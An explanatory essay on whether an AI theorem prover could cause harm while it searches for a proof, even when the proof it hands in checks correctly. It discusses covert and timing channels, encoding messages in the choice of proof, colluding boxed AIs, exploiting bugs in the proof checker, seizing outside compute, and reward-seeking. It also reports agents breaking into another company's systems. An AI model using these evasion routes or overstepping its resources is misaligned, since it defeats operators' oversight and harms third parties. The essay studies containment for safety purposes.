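# What a dangerous AI prover could do while it searches for a proof

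## Proof checking and the search that comes before it

An AI prover is an AI system that searches for mathematical proofs in a form that a computer can check. Mathematicians use provers to settle open problems, and programmers use them to show that software meets its requirements. Some AI safety researchers also want to use them to prove that other AI systems will stay within limits that people have set. These plans rely heavily on the fact that a small program can check a proof without any information about who or what found it. People can therefore rely on a proof that passes the check even if they don't trust the prover. But the prover is also a running system, perhaps a very capable one with tools and a network connection, and a dangerous prover could do harm while it searches even if its proof is correct.

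### Formal proofs and the programs that check them

An ordinary proof is an argument for other mathematicians, who fill in the steps the writer skips. In a formal proof, the author writes the theorem and every step in an artificial language with exact rules. Each step must follow by one of those rules from earlier steps or from the axioms, which are the starting assumptions.

People write formal proofs with software called a proof assistant. In the usual design, a small kernel mechanically checks every step, and libraries of definitions and theorems are built around it. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) traces this design to two early systems, Stanford LCF and Edinburgh LCF. Most current AI work uses the proof assistant Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft Research in 2013. Lean's community library, Mathlib, held over two million lines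 of mathematics by 2025.

Trust in a Lean proof depends on the kernel. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a handbook on the subject, defines the kernel as a program with only the minimum machinery for constructing statements of Lean's logic and checking them. Code outside the kernel can be complex and buggy without undermining that trust. For example, Lean has hundreds of tactics, small programs that build pieces of a proof automatically. If an honest mistake in a tactic makes it produce a faulty piece, the kernel rejects that piece.

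ZIB (2024), a research institute in Berlin, introduces newcomers to Lean with the theorem that the sum of two even integers is even. Here is a lightly adapted version, with a first attempt at a proof:

```lean
theorem even_add_even (m n : ℤ)
    (hm : Even m) (hn : Even n) : Even (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨s, hs⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨t, ht⟩ := hn
  use s
  rw [hs, ht]
```

The first two lines state the theorem. In them, `m` and `n` are integers, `hm` and `hn` are the assumptions that each is even, and the claim comes after the last single colon. Mathlib defines an integer as even if it equals r + r for some integer r, so to prove that m + n is even, one has to find a suitable r. Lean does not find it automatically. In an online discussion (Buzzard, Carneiro and Wieser, 2020), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard explained that even the claim that 2 is even does not reduce to "true" by itself, because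 "you need to input an idea".

The two `obtain` lines unpack the assumptions into a number s with m = s + s and a number t with n = t + t. The next line offers s as the r for the sum, and the last line substitutes what is known about m and n. Lean then reports an error and displays the goal that remains:

```lean
⊢ s + s + (t + t) = s + s
```

This equation is false unless t is zero, so no further line can rescue the attempt. The idea was wrong. But the display also hints at the repair, since the right-hand side is missing its share of t. Replacing `use s` with `use s + t` changes the remaining goal to:

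```lean
⊢ s + s + (t + t) = s + t + (s + t)
```

The equation is now true, but Lean still reports an error because nothing in the proof yet justifies rearranging the terms. Adding the line `ring` calls a tactic that proves equations from the ordinary laws of addition and multiplication. No goals remain, so the tactics have assembled a complete proof. The kernel checks it, and Lean accepts the theorem.

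The Lean reference manual distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means. The kernel checks only whether the proof is valid. If somebody had defined `Even` wrongly, the kernel would accept a valid proof about the wrong property, and only a person reading the definition would notice.

### Why finding is hard and checking is cheap

This toy example took three tries, and each took only a moment to check. The gap between searching and checking widens very fast as proofs get longer. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) points out that a proof is a string of symbols, and that the number of candidate strings grows exponentially with the length allowed. With an alphabet of just two symbols there are 2ⁿ strings of length n, which for n = 100 is about 10³⁰. A checker has to go through only one of them. The paper's example is the verifier for Metamath,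 another formal proof system, which is about 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof.

A sensible prover looks for intermediate results that divide the problem, rather than trying all the strings. If a proof of length 2n splits into two halves that a prover can search for separately, the number of candidates falls from 2²ⁿ to 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ, or from about 10³⁰ to about 2 × 10¹⁵ when n is 50. Choosing where to split the proof takes an idea, just as choosing r did, and there is no general method for finding ideas. As Buzzard remarked in the same discussion, an algorithm that could tell which propositions are true would contradict Gödel's theorem.

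A recent case shows how much longer it can take to find a proof than to check it. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about a function closely tied to the prime numbers. He had found the proof, about 17 million lines of Lean, with the company's AI model Claude. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, a Japanese news report, the work began in earnest on October 6 and reached its goal on November 16. One independent checker then accepted the proof in about 28 minutes and another in a little over three minutes.

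Kernels are small, but the people who write them can still make mistakes. On July 22, 2026, Lean (2026) released a repair for a kernel bug that let a malicious program get any theorem accepted, including a false one. Six days later, Lean (2026) released a repair for a second such bug. The standard remedy is to run several kernels. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of Lean's kernel in different languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another. However, Ramana Kumar, who discovered the second July bug, showed that a single proof could exploit it together with an unrelated bug in an independent checker.

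### Accepting code from strangers

The idea of accepting an untrusted producer's work because it comes with a proof goes back to a problem with operating systems. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, wanted to let users' programs run inside the core of an operating system, called the kernel (unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant). A faulty program there can corrupt everything else, and the usual protections slow programs down by checking them as they run. Necula and Lee instead attached a safety proof to each program. They tested this on packet filters, which pick out the network messages an application should receive. The operating system checked each filter's proof once, in 1 to 3 milliseconds, and then ran the filter at full speed.

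In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), Necula worked out the method in more detail. The consumer, meaning the system that will run the code, publishes a safety policy with exact rules for what a program may do. A mechanical procedure computes a logical formula, called the verification condition, from the program's instructions. For example, an instruction that reads from a memory address adds the requirement that the program may read that address. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy. The producer proves the formula and ships the proof with the code. The consumer recomputes the formula, checks that the proof proves it, and runs the program if the check succeeds.

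Under this scheme, an attacker gains nothing by tampering with the code. Altered code usually yields a different formula, so the old proof is no longer valid. If the proof is still valid, the altered code is also safe. The consumer has to trust its own policy and a simple proof validator, but doesn't need to know anything about the producer.

The producer does all the hard work in advance, by any means available, from computationally intensive program analysis to asking a person for help. Necula's prover was a simple logic program that searched depth-first for a proof. There was little reason to worry that such a program might do anything else while it searched.

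Lean's users now deal with AI producers in much the same way. Lean's developers group unreviewed AI-generated proofs with possibly malicious ones, and for high-stakes cases they recommend a tool called comparator. The user writes the theorem statement in a trusted file. Because building a Lean file can run arbitrary code, comparator builds the submitted proof inside a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it. It then replays the proof through the kernel, outside the sandbox, and confirms that it proves the theorem in the trusted file. Lean's public leaderboard for AI systems verifies every submitted solution this way.

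### From proof-carrying code to guaranteed-safe AI

Tegmark and Omohundro want to control AI systems more capable than people by extending proof-carrying code to them. Powerful hardware would run only code that comes with a proof that it meets a specification. A powerful AI may write the code and find the proof, but people must write the verifier that checks the proof, which would be perhaps a few hundred lines long. People have to understand the specification and the verifier, but not the proof, which may be too complex for anyone to follow. However intelligent an AI is, it cannot prove a falsehood, so the check works just as well when the AI's aims conflict with those of the people relying on it.

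The Riemann proof supports this argument for mathematics. Nobody can read its 17 million lines, and Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Alpöge does not yet understand all the arguments in them. The non-profit that develops Lean still declared "full confidence" in the proof a day after its release. The part that people had to understand was short. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had reported on a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib more than a year earlier, so the specification existed before the prover started work. The reviewers confirmed that the proof established the right statement and used no extra assumptions.

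Safety is much harder to state than the Riemann hypothesis, because whether an action is safe depends on what it does to the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, drew several earlier proposals, Tegmark and Omohundro's among them, into one framework with three parts:

- The **world model** is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings.
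- The **safety specification** is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- The **verifier** provides a proof, or some other quantitative guarantee, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

For a self-driving car, the world model would cover other road users, the weather and the car's own components, with probabilities for what each might do. The specification would be a set of driving rules. The verifier would have to show that the car follows the rules in every situation the model allows, or that the chance of a violation stays below some bound.

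A safety proof holds only relative to the world model, and Dalrymple and colleagues calculate how much errors in the model weaken the guarantee. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the system is safe for n steps if the model is right. Then the system is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in ten thousand and n is a thousand, a flawless proof guarantees only about a 90 percent probability of safety.

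This kind of verification takes an enormous amount of specialist labour, even for fairly simple software, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training AI systems to do much of it at close to expert level. They describe an agent that interacts only with a formal theorem prover and can only add to a library of proven facts. They argue that such an agent would never encounter an action that could meaningfully influence the real world. AI would also help with the world model. For example, language models could write parts of it as programs. ARIA, a British research funding agency, has since backed a programme along these lines. The framework itself neither requires nor rules out containment, the measures that limit what an AI system can affect. Its guarantee comes from the verifier and the world model, regardless of how the system was made.

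### What a search looks like now

Early AI provers for Lean were specialised networks that proposed one tactic at a time, while a search program explored the tree of possible continuations and backed out of dead ends. Yao describes a newer approach that gives access to Lean to a general-purpose language model, the sort that also writes software and answers questions. The model receives a statement, searches Mathlib for useful theorems and writes a candidate proof. It then runs Lean on the proof, reads the errors and remaining goals, and revises. As in the even-number example, it repeats this loop until Lean accepts the proof or the budget runs out.

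Yao tested the loop on 423 specifications that each required a model to write both a program and a proof that the program was correct. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 95.0 percent of them within 50 calls to the model. Yao also tried running many searches under one coordinating model that sent out subagents and chose which of their lines of work to continue. The better version of this setup solved a wider range of the medium-difficulty problems at lower cost, though a single agent working without interruption did better on the hardest ones.

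By late 2026 the best provers had gone far beyond exercises of this kind, as the Riemann proof shows. The search for that proof lasted about six weeks. Alpöge steered it towards certain approaches at first, but he says Claude was far ahead of him by the final stages.

A run is everything the prover does between receiving a problem and stopping, including every program it starts and every message it sends. The output is the one object that goes to the checker at the end. The difference hardly mattered in Necula's experiments, since a depth-first search does little besides produce its output. A general-purpose model can do much more during a run. According to Yao, the common tools for AI agents now include web search, a command line for running code, and connections to outside services. Not every prover has these tools, but a model that can use Lean can generally use them too.

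Tegmark and Omohundro observe that an AI's computations are dangerous to people only when they lead to harmful actions in the world. A prover with tools is already acting in the world long before there is a proof to check. Suppose the prover is capable enough to cause serious harm and has aims its operators would reject. The checker will deal with whatever proof it hands over, but that leaves the question of what else could happen while the prover is searching for one.

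## Why a valid proof says nothing about how it was found

Suppose two provers receive the theorem about even numbers from the Lean example, and both hand in the same repaired proof, character for character. One prover only edited its file and ran Lean three times. The other did the same, but between attempts it also rented a server with its operators' money and copied some of their files to it. Lean accepts both proofs because both are valid.

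We can represent a run as a pair (p, e), where p is the prover's output and e is every change the prover causes in the world other than through that output. The checker is a function V that takes only p as input and returns "accept" or "reject". Any two runs (p, e₁) and (p, e₂) therefore get the same verdict, V(p), however much e₁ and e₂ differ. Improving the checker doesn't change this, even if its kernel has no bugs and the theorem statement means exactly what its author intended.

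What would have to be true for "accepted" to imply "harmless"? Let R be the set of all runs that could happen in a given set-up, and let A be the set of effects that the operators would find acceptable. The implication is then:

> For every (p, e) in R: if V(p) = accept, then e is in A.

This implication is false if even one possible run ends in an accepted proof and has unacceptable effects. Whether such a run exists depends on R, and so on what the prover can do with its tools and connections. Changing V alone could make the implication true, but only if the new V rejected more proofs. A checker that rejected every proof would make it trivially true but prevent none of the effects, because the prover has already rented the server by the time the checker runs. The operators want a stronger statement, without the condition about V: for every (p, e) in R, e is in A. Containment means arranging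 the set-up so that this statement holds.

The checker's verdict can still be statistical evidence about the run. If harmful runs usually ended without a proof, perhaps because the prover spent its budget on other things, then an accepted proof would be mildly reassuring. The correlation could also go the other way, since a proof of a famous open problem shows that the prover is very capable, and a very capable prover could do the most harm. The checker guarantees neither correlation. The argument shows only that an accepted proof doesn't rule out harm, not that any particular prover would do harm.

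A prover's run can affect the world along several paths. One goes from the run to its output, then to the checker, and, if the proof passes, to the people who use the theorem or install the program it certifies. The other paths start during the run and bypass the checker, so no improvement to the checker can affect them. For example, the prover may send a request that a website's computers act on, start jobs on processors that somebody else needs, ask for more time in a message that an operator reads, or save a file that another program opens the next day.

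Most of the effects also happen before the check, because operators can run the checker only after the search has produced something to check. If the checker rejects the proof, discarding p doesn't undo e. A search that never finds a proof also has effects, and nothing from it reaches the checker.

### Two illustrative calculations

An example with invented numbers shows how much of the risk a check can remove. Suppose a project with a powerful prover has a 2 percent chance of causing serious harm through its output, for example because people install a program with a hidden flaw, and a 3 percent chance of causing it through the run itself. A checker that stops all but one in a thousand harmful outputs reduces the first risk to 0.002 percent. The total chance of harm is then between 3 and 3.002 percent, depending on how often the two kinds of harm occur together. A checker a thousand times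 better would lower this total by less than 0.002 percentage points, while halving the risk from the run would lower it to about 1.5 percent.

A small risk per search can also add up, because provers often fail and operators try again. If each search independently has a 0.1 percent chance of a harmful effect, the chance of at least one harmful effect in 4,000 searches is 1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰⁰, or about 98 percent.

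Suppose also that only 100 of the 4,000 searches end in an accepted proof. Somebody who counted only those 100 would put the chance of harm at about 9.5 percent and miss the risk from the 3,900 failed searches. To keep the chance of harm across all 4,000 below 1 percent, the operators would have to reduce the risk of each search to about one in 400,000.

The weak point here is the assumption that searches are independent, since copies of one model have a lot in common. In the extreme case, there is a 0.1 percent chance that the model does harm in every search and a 99.9 percent chance that it never does any, so 4,000 searches are no more likely to lead to harm than one. Real provers probably fall between this extreme and full independence, since the copies share whatever aims they have but work on different problems with different tools. Operators might also notice the first incident and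 stop the searches, but that would only prevent later incidents.

### Confinement and noninterference

Computer scientists worked on this problem long before there were AI provers. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data. Even if the computer blocks all unauthorized access, the program can harm the customer by doing its job badly or by leaking the data to the program's owner. Lampson pointed out that the customer can detect bad work from the incorrect outputs, but a leak generally leaves no sign.

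Lampson thought that bad work by a program had no general technical solution short of program certification. For mathematical proofs, a checker now provides something very close to that. But a flawless output is no evidence that the program didn't leak information. Lampson defined the confinement problem as constraining a program while it runs so that it cannot transmit information to any program except its caller. He stressed that confinement is a constraint somebody imposes when the program runs, not an intrinsic property of the program.

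Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are obvious, such as writing to a file that the owner can read later, but others are much less so. If the owner gets a copy of the customer's bill, the service can encode a few bits in the amount. On a system that doesn't let one program read a file while another writes to it, the service can signal a bit by opening a file or leaving it closed, and the owner's program can read the bit by trying to open the same file. Two more files signal when a bit is ready and when it has arrived. The service can also vary how much it computes and how often it uses the disk, so that another program can read a message from changes in the computer's speed. Lampson introduced the term covert channel for a path like this last one, which nobody intended to carry information.

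Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would block every leak. Lampson considered this rule quite impractical and proposed a weaker one, which requires every program that a confined program calls to be either trusted or confined too. That is still demanding for a modern prover, because Lean, the command line, the search tool for Mathlib and every service the prover reaches over a network would each have to be trusted or confined.

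Lampson worried about secrets, but a prover can do harm without leaking any. In *Security Policies and Security Models*, Goguen and Meseguer (1982) gave a definition broad enough to cover both kinds of harm. They describe a system by the commands its users give and the outputs each user sees. One group of users is noninterfering with another if deleting all of the first group's commands from any sequence of commands would not change the output that each member of the second group sees afterward.

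In their example, a file doesn't exist at first. If the commands for creating, changing and deleting it do not interfere with a certain user, the system will always report to that user that the file doesn't exist, no matter what other people have done with those commands.

The same test works for a prover. The prover passes if deleting everything it did from the history of the run would change nothing that anybody outside sees. A prover that rented a server fails, because the server's owner would see one fewer order. The test is stricter than safety requires, since even a harmless order fails it. It also covers only what the model of the system includes. Goguen and Meseguer note that users may get information in ways outside the system, and they do not try to describe those ways.

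A prover that passed this test completely would be useless, because nobody would ever receive its proof. The operators need a policy that allows influence along one route and forbids it along all others. Security researchers call this channel control. *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) illustrates it with a device that encrypts messages before they go out on a network. Messages arrive unencrypted on the "red" side and leave on the "black" side. The body of each message has to pass through the encryption unit, while the address, which has to stay readable, goes through a separate bypass. The policy lets the red side influence the black side only through those two components.

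A prover, a checker and the outside world are related in the same way. The prover is allowed to influence the world, but only through the checker. Rushby adds that specifying what the components in between must do is a separate problem. Proof checking solves that problem very well, since it fixes exactly what the checker has to do. But it doesn't establish that all of the prover's influence passes through the checker.

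Researchers found it hard even to state such a policy correctly. Rushby wrote that Goguen and Meseguer's first attempt was wrong, as they later recognized. Haigh and Young found a satisfactory definition, in which an action on the red side may affect the black side only if the encryption unit or the bypass acts in between. They also offered a theorem for showing that a system obeys such a policy, but Rushby argued that the theorem was incorrect and had a computer verify his replacement.

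The operators could record everything that happens during a run and check the record along with the proof, but this would work only for some rules. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the example of a rule that a system may not write to the network after reading from a file, which anyone can check against the record of a single run. Even a perfect record of one run can't establish noninterference, because whether noninterference allows a run depends on whether another run, with some of the commands deleted, would have looked the same from outside. Clarkson and Schneider call a property of the set of all possible runs, such as noninterference, a hyperproperty. For example, a record might show that the prover used the disk in an odd rhythm, but the rhythm is a message only if the prover could have used a different one to convey something else. Records are still worth keeping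 because they can reveal a rented server, though only after the fact unless somebody watches the run and can stop it, in which case the watching is part of the containment.

### The choice of proof, the time of arrival and the refusal to answer

The pair (p, e) is easy to apply when the output is a file and the effect is a rented server. It is harder to apply to things people learn from the output that the checker cannot judge. *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (Christiano, 2010) explores several of these with a thought experiment about a genie that is far more intelligent than all human scientists together and wants to destroy civilization. The genie sits in a bottle and can communicate only through a filter, which its owner can program in any way.

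Christiano objects that even if the filter lets through only valid proofs of the Riemann hypothesis, a valid proof might still contain an encoded threat that tricks people into giving the genie more influence. Most theorems have many proofs, and the genie gets to choose among them. Even the small proof about even numbers works with either `use s + t` or `use t + s`. A prover could use this choice to send one bit to anybody who knew what to look for, and a proof of 17 million lines has room for a great many such choices. The checker receives these choices as part of p, but it accepts every valid proof, whichever choices the prover made. A reader commenting on Christiano's post described the danger as correct information "which has all of its degrees of freedom besides correctness optimized against you".

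Clarkson and Schneider describe the same difficulty in a simpler system, which can output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, with no rule for choosing among them. The set of possible outputs is the same whatever the secret is, so the system satisfies a policy that this set must not depend on the secret. A programmer could replace this system with one that always outputs the secret bit. The new system violates the policy, even though the old one could have produced any of its outputs. "Output any valid proof" is a similarly loose requirement, and a prover that chooses its proof to send a message fully satisfies it.

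In an earlier post, *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, Christiano noted that a boxed AI has less influence if the problem has only one solution. The genie post describes a way to ensure this. The filter tells the owner only whether the genie has supplied a valid proof of the kind requested. The owner asks for a proof of length 1, then length 2, and so on until the answer is yes. The owner then asks whether there is a proof of that length beginning with 0, and if not, with 1, and works out each later symbol the same way. The whole procedure takes up to two questions per symbol, each put to a fresh genie. The result is the alphabetically first of the shortest proofs, so no genie has any choice left. Christiano estimated that a cleverer version would need only about 80 questions for a proof a trillion symbols long.

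The genie could still hide a message in a yes or no if it decided when to answer. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, define timing channels as ones that transmit information by when something happens rather than by what happens. In Christiano's scheme, the filter accepts proofs only during the first ten minutes and always reports after exactly ten. In terms of the pair, the time of arrival belongs to e, and a checker's verdict on a file doesn't depend on it. Only a mechanism around the prover that holds the answer until a fixed time can remove the variation in timing.

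Refusing to answer is harder to deal with. A checker can confirm that a prover has found a proof, but it can't confirm that a silent prover was unable to find one. People may respond to the silence by giving up on a true conjecture, or by giving the prover more computing time and better tools. Some formal definitions of secure information flow tolerate this sort of channel. Clarkson and Schneider mention a definition that allows a system to leak information through whether it finishes.

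Christiano tried to use incentives to stop a genie from strategically withholding a proof. The owner frees a genie that supplies a proof and destroys one that doesn't, and the scheme assumes that the genie cares more about this than about destroying civilization. Readers objected that the genies might cooperate by predicting one another. Each could withhold its proof unless that proof contained a message that would help to build a free AI serving all their goals. By withholding the short proofs, the genies would steer the owner towards a longer one that they had chosen. Christiano agreed that this would defeat the scheme if the genies valued later control of the world above immediate release, and eventually added a note to the post that the scheme "doesn't work at all". The scheme's safety had depended on an assumption about what the genies wanted, and proof checking was supposed to make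 such assumptions unnecessary.

### Whether the prover needs to be safe

Tegmark and Omohundro are right that a valid proof from a hostile AI is as good as any other, and the argument about (p, e) doesn't weaken this. Some supporters of proof checking go further and suggest that people can let untrusted AIs produce designs and software, require a proof for each, and then use the results without concern for the AIs that made them. This would follow if the AIs did nothing except produce the results.

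With proof-carrying code, it was reasonable to believe that checking the proof was enough. The producer was a stranger who had already written the program on another computer. The consumer only had to decide whether to install it, and that decision wouldn't change what the producer had done. The operators of an AI prover start the search themselves, so they have to decide whether to let the prover run before there is a proof to check.

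A defender of the wider claim could reply that a prover can do serious harm only by gaining access to something dangerous, so the checks should go there. If power stations, DNA synthesis machines and large computing centres rejected every command that came without a safety proof, a prover that escaped onto the network would find much less to misuse. This reply has some force, and such protections would be valuable for other reasons too. But most of them don't exist yet, and the plan is to build them with the help of AI provers, which would have to run before the protections were in place.

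The plan also leaves the prover's status unclear. If powerful hardware may run only code that comes with a safety proof, the prover needs a proof of its own before it may search for others, and somebody else has to find that proof. If the prover is exempt from the rule, the most capable program in the scheme is unverified. Designers of secure systems similarly used to exempt certain "trusted processes" from the security policy. In 1982, Goguen and Meseguer objected that it was unnecessarily dangerous to let any part of a system act without restriction. They preferred to state exactly how each part may interact with the rest, and then to verify it.

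Dalrymple and colleagues are more careful. They write that their framework "remains agnostic" about which containment methods people use, but their definition of a guaranteed-safe system also includes the condition that the world model should cover all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that are relevant to the specification, and should overestimate them where feasible.

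Whether this condition covers the search depends on which AI system the guarantee is for. Suppose a prover designs a controller for a self-driving car and proves the controller safe. The guarantee is for the controller, so the world model describes what the controller's decisions lead to on the road. The prover's run ended before the guarantee began, so it isn't among the controller's future effects. In this case the framework can leave open whether the prover was contained, but the guarantee doesn't cover the search.

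If the guarantee is for the prover, the world model has to cover the effects of running it. A prover with an open network connection can have very different effects from the same prover on an isolated machine, so the world model has to describe the containment, which the framework could otherwise leave unspecified. For example, Dalrymple and colleagues argue that their proposed library-building agent is safe because it can act on very little. That is a claim about the agent's surroundings, and no proof in the library supports it.

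### What a specification of the search would specify

The operators could try to write a safety specification for the search itself and prove that the search meets it. They would have to prove the statement that defined containment above, that every run in R has effects in A. One way would be to prove that this particular model never chooses a harmful action, even when it has the opportunity. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems pose difficulties for formal verification beyond those of ordinary software, and nobody can currently prove anything of the kind about a large, general-purpose language model. If somebody could prove it about the prover, the prover wouldn't be dangerous and the operators wouldn't need to contain it.

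The other way is to assume nothing about what the prover will choose. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend something similar for human beings, whose behaviour is too complex for a model that is both accurate and understandable. Their world model would specify a whole set of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier would have to show that the specification holds for every one of them. The same can be done with a prover. Let b be any sequence of actions that the prover might attempt, including the worst, and let C(b) be the effects that the set-up allows those actions to have. The specification becomes:

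> For every b: C(b) is in A.

The specification began as a description of the search, but it no longer depends on the prover and now describes only the container, C. The remaining proof concerns which commands the tools will carry out, which network addresses the prover can reach, and what other programs on the same computer can observe.

How hard this is to prove depends largely on A. If the operators let the prover use the internet, A has to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. This is very hard because an ordinary-looking request can trigger an unknown fault in a server. To show that no sequence of requests will ever trigger such a fault, the operators would need an accurate model of every machine the prover could reach.

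If the operators cut every connection except the one to the checker, A can be much simpler: nothing outside changes, except that a file arrives at a fixed time. This is channel control in Rushby's sense. The operators then have to model one computer instead of the whole internet, although the prover can still choose which proof to send, or send nothing. Either way, they need the proof, or some other good reason for confidence in the container, before they start the prover, so they can't rely on the prover to find it.

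## Whether a proof searcher would have any reason to act on the world

A good container costs money and makes a prover less convenient to use. Operators could skip most of the containment work if the prover had no reason to do anything except mathematics. The argument so far rests on the assumption that the prover has aims its operators would reject, or pursues its task in ways they would reject. A reader could reasonably ask why a system that searches for proofs would do either.

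### The Riemann hypothesis catastrophe

In a well-known thought experiment, a program that has to settle the Riemann hypothesis takes over all of Earth's resources to build more powerful supercomputers. People usually credit the idea to Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, although Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* does so only tentatively. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed a similar scenario in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* recounts that Bostrom's AI turns the solar system into computronium, which is matter arranged for computing. In both stories, the AI acts to get resources for computing, not out of hostility to people.

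The story draws on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals tend to pursue some of the same means because these help with almost any goal. Steve Omohundro, who later wrote *Provably Safe Systems* with Tegmark, listed several such means in 2008, including acquiring resources and staying in operation. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a machine that has to fetch coffee. It can't do so if somebody switches it off, so even this modest goal gives it a reason to stay on.

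The story holds only if more computing would help with the proof and nothing in the prover's goal limits how much effort it spends. The prover must also have enough information about the world to identify where more computing could come from, and be able to act on that information.

More computing power helps a prover search for a proof, at least up to a point. Adding processors never lowers its chance of finding the proof, because it can leave the spare ones idle, but at some point they may barely raise it. Once the prover has the proof, more processors are no use, except perhaps to check it again.

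A prover that maximizes only P(c), its chance of finding a proof with c units of computing, will take any extra computing that helps, however slightly. If it instead maximizes P(c) − kc, where k is a penalty per unit of computing, it will stop when another unit would raise P by less than k. Suppose 1,000 more processor-days would raise the chance of a proof from 90 to 91 percent. With a penalty of 0.01 percentage points per processor-day, they would add one point and subtract ten, so the prover would not seek them.

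Operators set budgets, but a budget limits only the computing they provide, and the prover may not count using more as a drawback. If it chooses actions only by their effect on P(c), it will treat an exhausted budget as an obstacle and see no drawback in using other people's processors. Deadlines don't remove this incentive, because a prover will get further in a day with a thousand stolen processors than with one of its own.

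Knowledge of the world varies a lot between provers. A small network trained only on Lean files would have no information about data centres, but a general-purpose language model's training data includes text about cloud providers, prices, passwords and system administrators. The ability to act depends on the prover's tools and connections. Operators have the most direct control over this last premise, that the prover is able to act, and it is the one containment is meant to make false.

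The story also assumes that the prover cares about nothing but its proof. A mathematician desperate to settle the hypothesis still wouldn't rob a bank to pay for computers, partly for fear of prison but also because robbery is wrong. AI companies train their general-purpose models to follow instructions and avoid harm. If that training works, a prover trained this way could know how to take over other people's computers, be able to do it, and still choose not to. This is probably the best reason to doubt the story, but it depends on training giving the prover the right aims.

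### What the 2026 proof can and cannot show

In November 2026, someone used an AI system to prove the hypothesis. The search produced 175,187 Lean files, according to Techno-Science, and there are no public reports that the system tried to seize anything.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about AI for decades, was alarmed by the proof. Understanding AI quotes his view that people had named this theorem in advance as the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He compared the news to a private company announcing that it had produced a million tons of partly enriched uranium. The same article suggests that the model's intelligence may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, so it could solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Both views are about the model's abilities, not whether it would have any reason to act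 on the world. Even the second offers little reassurance about containment, because finding and using other people's computers mostly takes coding skill.

The case refutes the strongest version of the story, in which any AI able to prove the hypothesis would first grab all the computing it could. It also suggests that the problem needed far less computing than in the story, since six weeks of work with a company's model were enough. *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI had announced a proof of a major stepping stone, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, on October 6. Because P(c) was already high, a solar system's worth of processors would have added little.

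One uneventful search is weak evidence about other searches. If a fraction q of such searches went badly wrong, the chance of a given one going well would be 1 − q. Even if half of them went wrong, a single good one would be unsurprising. By the usual 5 percent standard, one good search rules out only values of q above 95 percent.

Hindustan Times reports that mathematicians have solved hundreds of long-standing problems with AI since September, so there have been many more cases than one. If 300 independent searches had all gone well, q would probably be below 1 percent. But outsiders can count only the proofs, and they can't tell from a proof how the search went.

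The published cases are also the ones in which the search was going well. A prover has the most to gain from unwanted methods when it is stuck or short of computing power, and such searches are seldom reported. When OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, they were working on evaluation tasks that had turned out to have no legitimate solution. Claude, by contrast, was making progress on a solvable problem, with a mathematician available to help and an AI company's support.

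### Wanting the proof and wanting it accepted

The goal of Minsky's machine is the proof itself. It uses bad means only because they help it find the proof, and it has no use for them afterward. A prover's goal might instead be to get the checker to accept its file, because training rewarded acceptance.

Aiming for a proof and aiming for the checker's acceptance lead to the same behaviour if the checker is perfect and runs on a secure computer. They lead to different behaviour if the kernel has a bug, as Lean's did twice in July 2026, or if the prover can reach the computer that records the verdict. A false "accept" helps only a prover that aims for acceptance, which gives that prover a reason to study the checker's surroundings and interfere with them.

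This possibility comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend it for provers, with proofs that pass the check counted as successes. The model may learn to care about the task or about the grader, and nobody can tell which by watching it as long as the grader rewards the right things.

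Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart by changing what a model believes about its grader. The project was a joint effort of OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. The researchers had an AI write thousands of articles, memos and other documents about a fictional world. In one set, the grader prefers one thing and another authority, such as the model's users, prefers the opposite. A second set swaps the two preferences. They then trained one copy of the model on each set and compared how the copies behaved. If R is the rate at which a copy does some thing f, the measure is:

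> R(grader wants f, users want the opposite) − R(grader wants the opposite, users want f)

A positive difference means that the model sides with the grader. Documents about the grader alone wouldn't have worked because, in early trials, models that read about one authority's preference assumed that the others shared it. A model that wanted to please its users would therefore also have done what the grader liked.

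Most of the tests concerned harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues first trained three versions of an OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right authority in most comparisons. The main exception was the version trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four evaluations.

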